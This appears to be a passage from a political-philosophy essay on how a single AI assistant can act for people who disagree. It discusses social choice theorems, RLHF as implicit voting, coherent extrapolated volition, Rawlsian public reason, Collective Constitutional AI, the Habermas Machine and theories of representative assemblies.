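List and Pettit also mention a milder version of the second option, in which one person decides only when the votes conflict, and the members can appeal that person's decision. This might suit a shared agent well. Votes would settle most questions, and when they conflicted, the agent would say which judgment it had set aside. It would have much less discretion than the Hobbesian representative.

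### Group agents and artificial ones

A group that forms consistent judgments and acts on them may count as an agent in its own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List sets three conditions for agency: representations of how things are, goals, and the ability to act on those representations in pursuit of those goals. Companies, courts and states can meet these conditions, but the pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not, nor do workers who merely coordinate a strike.

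List's argument that group agents are real starts from social science. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as having goals, much as scholars of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as strategic players. If the best explanations of something's behaviour have to attribute a certain property to it, List argues, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has that property. Disagreement among the members, even about what the group is for, does not count against this.

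The discursive dilemma explains why a group agent is more than a summary of its members. When the researchers vote on premises, their views about the shutdown do not by themselves determine the group's view about it, and the three owners of the company could end up with a collective judgment that none of them holds. Such groups act as one without having a common will. Some scholars prefer to start with individuals. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026), for example, draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello to describe how people align their intentions, and contrasts this account with group agency.

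List also describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people rather than electronics as the hardware. On this view, the researchers had already built an artificial agent when they adopted a voting procedure. But List points out a difference that matters if they move that agent onto a computer. A group's attitudes depend entirely on those of its members, whereas human beings at most influence what an AI system believes and wants, by designing or operating it. An assistant that applies an agreed procedure to the researchers' votes is therefore part of the group agent. If it inspects the cooling system and decides for itself, it is a separate agent that the group has taken on. Showing that it is intelligent, or even a genuine agent, does not make its judgments theirs.

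List thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems into high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given that it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

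### Preferences and Arrow's theorem

The researchers must also choose between plans, and here too majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose Nadia ranks deadlines first, then important science, then equal shares. Viktor ranks science first, then equal shares, then deadlines. Omar ranks equal shares first, then deadlines, then science. Two of the three prefer deadlines to science, two prefer science to equal shares, and two prefer equal shares to deadlines. Whichever plan the assistant follows, a majority would prefer another.

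The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) how general this problem is. He considered rules that turn members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Such a rule must work for any set of individual rankings and must never produce a circular group ranking, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too, and the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules meeting these conditions are dictatorships, in which one member's preferences always prevail. A companion paper by List and Pettit, *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2004), compares this result with their own theorem and finds the two related, although neither follows trivially from the other.

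Current AI systems show why the condition about pairs of options matters. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. When the people disagree, this process aggregates their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot", because the voting rule is implicit in the mathematics of training.

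According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count when it has unlimited comparisons and a scoring model that can give any answer any score. An answer's Borda count measures how often a random person prefers it to a random alternative. This ranking favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers with narrower but stronger support, so it tends to produce compromises, which can be bland.

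The Borda count violates Arrow's condition about pairs. Suppose three of five people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Now add C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. The three people rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets six points and B gets seven. Adding a worse copy of B made B win, although nobody changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, which can produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

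Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict and discard the rest as noise. This produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A beats both rivals by three to two, so it wins again. The same five people get a different result because of a step that an engineer might regard as cleaning the data. Arrow's theorem means that no rule could have avoided every such problem, which is a reason to choose the rule openly rather than let the software determine it. The people who compare the answers are also a small, unelected sample of those who will use the model.

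### Harsanyi's theorem and the choice of weights

Arrow's rules use only rankings, which don't show whether a preference is mild or desperate. The economist John Harsanyi also used people's choices between risky prospects, which show how strongly they prefer one thing to another. If Rosa would accept a large risk of losing tomorrow's run to finish tonight's, tonight's matters much more to her.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) presents Harsanyi's aggregation theorem as needing only two main assumptions about the group. First, the group's preferences, like its members', must satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Second, the group must be indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. It follows that the group ranks its options by a weighted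 sum of the members' utilities. Yang and colleagues proposed this formula for an assistant with many users, so Harsanyi's theorem provides a reason for its form.

Harsanyi gives no reason for choosing any particular weights. The indifference condition alone allows a member's weight to be zero or negative, and only a stronger condition rules this out. The size of the weights also depends on how one person's utility compares with another's, which choices under risk do not reveal.

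The economist Peter Diamond objected to the theorem on grounds of fairness. If Omar and Rosa have equal claims to the last free hour, a weighted sum gives the same score to handing it to Omar and to tossing a coin. Most people would say the coin is fairer, because it gives Rosa a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that feeling fairly treated is part of Rosa's utility, but this makes utilities harder to measure.

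Recent work on alignment offers ways to build in such concerns. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person values an AI system's choices according to a fixed list of features, with their own weight on each feature. Everything about a model that matters to its users then fits into one list of numbers, which the researchers call its impact. The model's value to a person is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. A developer can look for the impact with the greatest total value across users, or for the greatest total that leaves nobody below some minimum. With such a minimum, the assistant could not sacrifice Rosa's work entirely just because doing so raised the total.

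They also examine rules that reward honesty. One is a random dictatorship, which picks a member by lot and follows that member's wishes. Nobody gains by misreporting, and a single model can reproduce the average effect of the lottery. Another rule holds a separate vote on each question the model will face and counts only which side each person takes. Viktor would gain nothing by exaggerating under this rule, but a researcher with an emergency would have no more influence than one with a mild preference. If the questions are logically connected and a simple majority decides each one, the discursive dilemma could also return.

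These results depend on the assumption about features and on knowing people's preferences, and some philosophers deny that preferences are the right target. Others would keep several statements, in proportion to their support, instead of picking a single winner. Even so, Wojtowicz and colleagues usefully improve on the hidden ballot, because people can see a limit on harm and argue about where to set it.

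### When the members expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the members agree about how likely each outcome is. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study the case where they disagree. They look for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs.

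In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it promises the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, and Critch and Russell prove that no fixed pair of weights can produce it.

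A Pareto-optimal agent must therefore let the weights change. It judges how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs, and it multiplies each person's weight by the probability which that person had given to what the agent then observed. Suppose Nadia and Omar start with equal weights. Nadia thought there was a 0.9 chance that the group's grant would be renewed, and Omar thought 0.3. The grant is renewed. Then:

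Nadia: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

Omar: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and 0.15 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.25

Nadia's interests now count three times as much as Omar's. If the grant had been refused, the factors would have been 0.1 and 0.7, and Omar would have had 87.5 per cent of the weight. The shifts also compound, so after three independent events like the first, with the same forecasts each time, Omar would have less than 4 per cent.

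Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, compares this to settling a bet, where each party accepts the policy because it expects to win. Critch and Russell want such policies partly for a practical reason. Two nations that disagree about the future might refuse to share a powerful AI system on fixed terms and race to build their own, but a policy that both expect to do well from could persuade them to share.

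Omar's representation is doubtful at 4 per cent. He is still represented in Hobbes's sense, since he authorised the policy and owns its results. But he is hardly represented in Pitkin's substantive sense, because an agent with these weights will rarely serve his interests when they conflict with Nadia's. Being wrong about a grant does not make Omar's work less important. Democracies do not reduce the weight of a citizen's vote for predicting the harvest badly, and if they did, people with better information would soon hold most of the power.

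The consent behind the bet is also weaker than it looks. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know the policy and each other's beliefs, and still disagree after taking those beliefs into account. Hardly anyone who installs an office assistant meets these conditions. Nadia and Omar both like the bet only because they disagree about the odds, so at least one of them is mistaken. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

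Critch accepts that Pareto-optimality is not enough, since a policy that ignores one party completely can satisfy it. Critch adds that each party should do at least as well as it would without an agreement, and warns that people may misreport their beliefs to gain priority. A minimum weight for every member would protect Omar further, but both parties would expect somewhat less at the outset, by their own estimates. The protection may not justify that loss for two companies that can absorb a lost wager, but it seems well worth it for the residents of a city, who cannot easily leave.

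### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal for aggregation, Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, covers everyone alive. It proposes that a superintelligent AI system should be built to begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky wrote the essay for the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and warned readers that it would soon be out of date.

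The system extrapolates a person's volition rather than their decision. If Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B, then his volition is box B. For harder questions, the system would model what Fred would want if he "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the person he wishes to be, and had developed further in the company of other people. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. If he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, then his volition does not include the murder.

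The system would do this for each person and then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many volitions without strong opposition. The strength and clarity of a preference would matter as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something would also take less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular future. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, that is no reason to fill people's lives with it now, but it may be a reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have.

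LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that where wishes conflict, the system should act only on the coherent parts and otherwise keep acceptable options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down. Holding back in this way resembles giving up completeness in List and Pettit's theorem, and has the same drawback, since people may need a decision exactly where they disagree.

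This kind of restraint does not protect minorities, however. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would form a coherent bloc and vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refuses to prevent this with a built-in bill of rights because he thinks the programmers who wrote it would be imposing their own morality on everyone, and would probably get some of the rights wrong. His safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the system off but not steer it. One person's veto is weak protection for more than a billion people, although Yudkowsky is right that someone would also have to write any list of rights.

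A more basic objection is that nobody has authorised their idealised self. Fred never appointed the wiser Fred to speak for him, and might not recognise him. Yudkowsky sees the danger in ordinary life, where he says a helpful friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He exempts the AI system partly because humans extrapolate unreliably and have a strong urge to meddle. This answers a worry about accuracy, but a politician who could predict Fred perfectly would still not have Fred's permission.

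The closest thing to an authorisation here is the approval that a child in Hobbes may later give to a guardian's actions. Coherent extrapolated volition counts this later approval in advance, but the wiser Fred may never exist, and then nobody will give it. Yudkowsky replies that the system would replace itself or shut down if the extrapolated volitions rejected it. This does not help the Fred who objects today, because the objections of predicted people count most. When asked what happens if someone disagrees with the system, Yudkowsky suggests that the system might properly remain silent.

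Yudkowsky describes the system as emergency first aid for a species in danger, to be replaced by direct voting once people were ready. He does not claim that it would have moral authority. Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking them, so this is a reasonable defence of brief and limited action. It would be harder to defend rewriting the basic rules of human life this way, especially as the system would judge when people were ready to vote. He has a better argument in a thought experiment about terrorists who are building such a system. He asks what advice he would give them, and what advice they would give him, if neither could tell the other to adopt their cause. He thinks each would tell the other to distrust their present opinions and to include all of humanity. If so, opponents might have reason to accept the procedure, even though none of them has authorised it.

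Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, stay closer to what people actually think. They borrow Hobbes's definition of will and define the will of humanity as the collection of every person's considered preferences about the future, including those that conflict. People could in principle report these preferences themselves, so no idealised self has to speak for them. Konya and colleagues say that turning this collection into a single decision requires an aggregation function, but they take no firm position on which one is right.

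## Shared terms: acting only on what all can accept

A voting rule has to give an answer however deeply people disagree, so some of them will always live under answers they reject. Other theorists hold that one agent may act for people who disagree if it acts only on principles that each of them has reason to accept, which limits what it can do. The four researchers on the cluster may never agree whether deadlines matter more than good science, but they could still agree that the assistant must not delete anyone's data and must treat everyone fairly.

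### Overlapping consensus and public reason

The best-known version of this view comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, mainly in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls thought that free people who reason carefully will still hold different religious and moral views, however long they argue. He therefore asked them to agree only on principles for the political institutions they share. He called agreement on such principles for different reasons an overlapping consensus. For example, a devout believer may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist may support it because nobody should have power over another person's mind.

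The agreement Rawls describes is more than a truce. Two armies that stop fighting because neither can win will start again when one gets stronger. The believer and the atheist would go on supporting freedom of conscience even if one of them gained the power to abolish it, because it follows from beliefs each already holds. Hobbes's subjects obey mainly because they fear the alternative. Rawls asks more of people than Hobbes did, and expects a more stable society as a result.

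Rawls calls the kind of argument that suits such a society "public reason". When officials and citizens decide basic political questions, they should offer reasons that people with other outlooks could also accept. By this standard, a judge may uphold a law because it protects public health, but not because scripture commands it. On the cluster, the assistant could justify dropping Viktor's job by a rule that all four researchers had agreed to, but not by Nadia's private theory of what makes science important.

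### Principles for AI that people could share

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies these ideas to AI. Gabriel argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory could not prove it to everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who disagreed, and could end in domination. Gabriel therefore proposes looking for principles specifically for AI that people can endorse for their own different reasons.

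Gabriel's main candidate for a worldwide consensus is human rights. Some people support them because they hold human life sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. But human rights give a machine limited guidance. Nearly everyone accepts a right not to suffer violence, which rules out some actions but leaves open what to do instead. Rights to food or health care would give developers more guidance, but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so somebody would have to work out what they require of an assistant.

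Published codes of AI ethics also show some agreement, but Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. He discusses a survey by Jobin and colleagues of 84 codes, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but large differences in what these words meant and in the proposals for applying them. Private companies had produced the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in them.

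Another method is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and perhaps open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. This agreement is only hypothetical, and Gabriel points out that a vote can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, as well as that the principle is justified. Without a vote, a thoughtful designer could write terms that everyone has reason to accept and build them into an AI system without asking anyone.

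### Norms for a system's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should be aligned with agreed norms rather than aggregated preferences. Each system should follow norms that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system has helped negotiate. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet a shared standard of good assistance, which would include respecting its user's choices and refusing to harm other people.

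Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that adding up preferences can answer the wrong question. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, most may say yes. The total measures enjoyment and ignores the claims of copyright holders, who might have a veto under a fair agreement. They also point out that people paid to rate a model's answers as helpful or harmless are already applying a norm, not reporting what they want for themselves.

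Norms should also be easier to agree on, because people who could never agree how to rank every possible outcome can often accept a limited list of requirements. They don't have to be especially benevolent, since companies and governments can accept norms because they gain from them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding standard, which requires giving each stakeholder a justification that none of them could reasonably reject.

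When people can't agree, a system could follow the norms they would have agreed to. But a hypothetical bargainer has no authority over the real person, which is also the difficulty with the wiser Fred in Yudkowsky's proposal. Or each party could run its own system. That works well for four researchers who want different writing assistants, but it doesn't settle how to divide a single budget of tokens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is most dangerous when one party's system seriously harms others. They hope the parties will then negotiate at least minimal safety standards.

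### Asking the public to write a constitution

Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic in which a model judges pairs of answers against a written list of principles, and the developer uses those judgments to train the finished model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public supply the principles.

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends. On a version of Polis, an online platform for deliberation, the participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and off-topic statements,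 which left 275.

To choose among these, software divided the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Each statement got a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement with 99 per cent support in A and 60 per cent in B has the support of 86 per cent of all participants, and scores 0.59. A statement with 86 per cent support in each group has the same overall support, but scores 0.74. The researchers kept the best-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have been included.

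Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 such principles. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution, but it put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. That is slightly inaccurate, because the formula can block a statement that a large majority likes if the smaller group is lukewarm. Still, the result is closer to broad acceptance than to terms that everybody can accept. A principle could pass when about 15 per cent of each group did not support it, and a minority too scattered to form its own group had no special protection.

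Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The models also handled disputed facts differently. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to take a view.

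Neither model favoured any part of the political spectrum more than the other model did. But the public model, produced by people who disagreed about politics but agreed on impartiality, gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often.

### The Habermas Machine

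A constitution sets general terms in advance, whereas Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is designed to find common ground on one question at a time. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The participants, usually in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

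Each participant first spends five minutes writing a private opinion. One language model drafts many possible statements for the group, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the drafts that participants see. The rule prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, so it avoids the problem that paraphrases cause for the Borda count. The participants then rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The machine revises the statement, and the participants rank the new versions, then choose between the best original and the best revision, all without talking to one another.

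In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The mediators had instructions and were offered a bonus, but they were not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, so participants may have preferred the machine's statements more because they were well written than because they treated dissenters better.

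The criticism stage did help dissenters. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Tessler and colleagues also measured where each text lay between agreement and disagreement with the proposal. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the original statements. That weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements.

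Dissenters had more than their share of influence over the text, but the discussion tended to move participants' own opinions towards the majority. The majority's share grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority's in 20 to 26 per cent. The margin between the two sides of a typical group widened by about eight percentage points, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions.

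DeepMind's team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 British people. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit, which had divided the country for years, did not change.

### Later public input and company constitutions

Companies have continued to ask the public about their models. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The views largely matched the document, and OpenAI changed it in some of the places where they differed. This was consultation, because OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to adopt.

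The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is close to Rawls. Where ethical traditions conflict, it directs Claude towards cooperation, compromise and ways of acting that a wide range of people could accept. It also gives tests for whether an attempt to gain or use power is legitimate: fairness of process, accountability to real checks such as courts and elections, and openness. The document itself does well on openness, since anyone can read it, but less well on accountability, because Anthropic writes and revises it and the people who use Claude cannot vote to change it.

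### One principle, two readings

Suppose the four researchers formally adopt the rule that the assistant must treat everyone fairly, and all of them mean it. One night Omar and Rosa have jobs of the same size and urgency, but there are only enough tokens for one. Rosa's jobs were passed over on the last three nights, each time by a proper application of the rules.

Omar thinks a fair procedure puts every job to the same test, even if its owner has had a bad week, so the assistant should toss a coin. Rosa judges fairness by results. She thinks a system in which the same person keeps losing is unfair however neutral each step was, so her job must go first. Both can quote the rule, but Omar's reading forbids what Rosa's requires. Gabriel finds the same division in debates about AI, where some people want fair systems to be free of harmful bias and others also care about who gains and loses from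 the technology.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) suggests keeping several conflicting measures of fairness, because each reflects how some person or group understands the word. This is sensible for checking a system afterwards. A monthly report could show Omar whether the procedure was neutral and Rosa how often she had lost. But the assistant has only enough tokens for one job tonight, and conflicting measures may not settle which one it should run.

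The agreement still rules out selling places in the queue or punishing Rosa for complaining, since no reading of "fairly" would allow either. But shared terms can exclude some decisions and leave several acceptable ones. Rawls expected this in politics, and thought that citizens who had argued in good faith would then have to vote. An assistant that acts only on shared terms must therefore refer such cases to its users or fall back on an aggregation rule.

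Some disagreements are left out of the shared terms. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI proposed both that an AI system should put the common good before individual rights and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement won enough support across the two groups, so the constitution doesn't address the question. Huang and colleagues also did not rank the principles that did pass, so the model had to make the trade-offs itself.

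### Who interprets the terms

Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, compares the problem with one in law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles or an ambulance responding to an emergency. Hart thought that every general word has a settled core of meaning and a disputed edge, where a judge must use discretion. Each judgment becomes a precedent, so the rule's meaning gradually becomes more definite.

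A model trained on a constitution interprets the words according to the meanings it learned in earlier training. One principle in the public constitution was "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked the resulting model for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution began one. The people who voted for the principle may have been thinking of threatening chatbots, and nobody had asked them about scary stories.

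Judges publish their reasons, and the losing side can often appeal, but a model's reading of a principle is harder to examine, even for its developer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well their model followed its constitution, and according to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow any specific principle. People who accept the terms without knowing how the model tends to interpret them don't quite know what they are accepting.

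Caputo's remedy is to have people vote on cases as well as principles. A language model would generate examples of how a principle might apply, and participants would mark those that fit what they meant. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observes that people often agree about a case while disagreeing about the theory behind it. Omar and Rosa might both accept that anyone who has lost five nights in a row goes first, Rosa because she thinks the result is just and Omar because the rule is clear and applies to everybody.

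This seems an improvement, and it would have caught the ghost story. But the model may generate only typical examples, as Caputo concedes, and miss the disputed cases where examples are most useful. Examples also won't settle every conflict. If Omar rejects the five-night rule too, more examples will only show more precisely where he and Rosa disagree.

### What a common statement leaves out

People can also endorse a statement because it is vague. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) raises this possibility about statements that language models write for groups. For example, "The assistant must treat everyone fairly" would probably get very high approval. High approval does not show that the group has made progress on the substance, since the wording may obscure the disagreement. Training a model to maximise approval can favour such wording.

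Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still differ. This is a good answer when the statement does describe those differences, but it is weaker for larger groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, warns that optimising for endorsement among many people might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further stages. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. But if one person at each table held the same unpopular view, every table could leave it out as the opinion of a single dissenter, even though 100 residents shared it.

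*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism requires value conflicts to stay visible during deliberation. A system should not hide a disagreement by echoing the user, and when it changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it had a reason or was only trying to please. Commercial pressures work against this. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the usual ways of deploying models reward a single coherent set of answers, which hides differences in judgment unless institutions commit to preserving them.

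One safeguard is to publish the dissent along with the agreement, as courts do. Another is to produce several statements. Lazar and Manuali describe a project by Fish and colleagues in which a model wrote a set of statements about abortion policy and each participant was assigned one. In that project, 84 per cent of participants said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Several statements represent a divided group more accurately than one, but they don't help an agent that must choose a single action.

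### Language models in formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali go further and argue that language models should have no role in formal democratic decisions. They judge the proposals by several democratic values, including equality, participation and the accountability of those in power. Their strongest argument is that democracy keeps the peace among people with opposed interests partly because those who lose a vote can see that they lost. Anyone can understand a majority vote and demand a recount.

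A person who loses because of a consensus statement produced by a language model has much less reason to accept the result. Nobody can inspect how the model reached the statement, and a second run might produce a different one. The model may be biased, or somebody may have manipulated it with hidden instructions, which becomes more tempting as the stakes rise. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that the experiments tell us much about real politics, because the participants had little at stake and had come prepared to compromise. They think language models would do more good in the informal public sphere, for instance by helping citizens find information or improving what social media shows them.

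Some of their evidence is that earlier models summarised long documents poorly, and models have improved a great deal since. The argument about losers does not depend on this evidence, because even a model that summarised perfectly would leave the minority without a procedure they could check.

The best reply separates writing a proposal from deciding on it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out that the Habermas Machine has an explicit voting rule, which anyone can examine or replace with one that gives minorities more weight. The opaque parts are the model that drafts the statements and the model that predicts people's rankings. The essay suggests showing participants the predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes. In the experiments, participants also ranked the selected drafts themselves, so a real vote decided each winning statement. Legislatures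 work somewhat like this, since officials draft most bills and elected members vote on them.

We think this reply succeeds if people cast the final votes and can put their own text on the ballot. The losers can then count the votes themselves, and a biased draft has to compete with other drafts. The reply fails if predicted votes replace real ones. It is incomplete if the machine alone chooses the options, because a group can vote freely on four drafts without ever seeing a fifth that it would have preferred.

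Some of what deliberation achieves may also require people to meet. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation, and Lazar and Manuali suspect people make concessions more readily face to face. Omar might let Rosa go first after seeing how tired she is, which he would not have learned from any statement. But meetings take time, and Lazar and Manuali think most voters' unwillingness to spend that time limits deliberation more than any shortage of mediators does.

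## Assembly: a plural people needs a plural body

Rawls expected citizens to vote on whatever their shared terms left unsettled. In most countries, a parliament of several hundred members votes for them. Some theorists think its size and disagreements are what allow it to act for a divided people, even though a small committee could decide faster. If they are right, no single representative can do the same, whether it is a king or an AI system.

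Mor (2014) states this view fully in the thesis *Law's Author, Things Personated, Political Representation*. Mor asks how people who are divided, and will stay divided, can govern themselves together, and argues that representation solves half of this problem and law solves the other half.

Suppose half of a country wants bars to close at ten and the other half wants them open all night. An assembly brings together a smaller number of people from each camp, and they still disagree. It then passes one law for every bar, say a closing time of one o'clock, though the country remains divided on the question. Debate alone would not have given the country a common rule. And because both camps were represented when the law was made, it is more than somebody's command.

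### Acting for people without representing them

Mor argues that Hobbes explained personation, which any account of government needs, but not representation. Hobbes made much the same argument in other books without using the word "representation". Mor concludes that Hobbes adopted the word in *Leviathan* mainly to turn it against his opponents. One of them, Henry Parker, had described parliament as a small-scale portrait of the whole people.

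The more serious complaint about personation is that Hobbes's subjects may go on disagreeing, but their disagreement need not appear anywhere in what the sovereign does. For Mor, a representative has to create some unity and also keep the division present. On this view, a monarch is not representative because it only unites, and neither is a perfect opinion poll, because it reproduces the people's differences and decides nothing.

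Mor illustrates the difference with a chain of five women. Alice lets Betsy cast her vote for her. Carol wins the election and takes a seat in parliament. Parliament gives its confidence to Doris as foreign minister, and Doris sends Ethel to argue the government's case abroad. Authority passes along the whole chain, but only Carol is a representative in Mor's sense. A shared agent would be more like Doris or Ethel, even if everyone had authorised it.

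This use of the word is much narrower than Pitkin's, so it can't refute someone who says that an assistant represents Rosa in the ordinary sense. But it does show what such an assistant leaves out. After the assistant has divided the tokens, the process has no place where others must hear Viktor's case against the division and where that case might win next time.

### What Rousseau and Sieyès contributed

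The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau opposed representation, but Mor finds the best foundation for it in Rousseau's *Social Contract* (1762). Rousseau separated sovereignty from government. Sovereignty is the power to make general laws, and it belongs to the whole people. Government is a smaller body that applies those laws to particular cases. The same individuals are citizens when they make the law and subjects when they obey it, and government stands between these two roles. Rousseau accepted a government of one person, as long as the law directed it.

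Even without reading Rousseau, the four researchers could use this distinction to accept a single scheduler while denying it any right to set its own priorities.

Rousseau is less helpful on how a divided people makes its laws. He relied on mass meetings of citizens, distrusted debate, and held that those who lost a vote had been mistaken about the general will. His system has no obvious place for someone who still thinks the majority is wrong.

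Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a priest who helped to draft France's revolutionary constitutions, thought that politics, like other work, benefits from specialisation, and that citizens govern better through representatives than directly. He held that representatives had to be free to change their minds, because nobody knows at the start of a debate what the general interest requires. In his view, individual interests should be allowed to "jostle and press" in public until an answer emerged.

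Sieyès also designed voting districts that had no governments of their own and existed only to elect deputies. A deputy therefore spoke for a district and for the whole nation at once. Ambassadors to the United Nations, by contrast, take instructions from their governments, and Mor denies that an assembly of such ambassadors is representative. Personal agents that could bargain only within fixed instructions would have the same defect, because no argument could change their goals.

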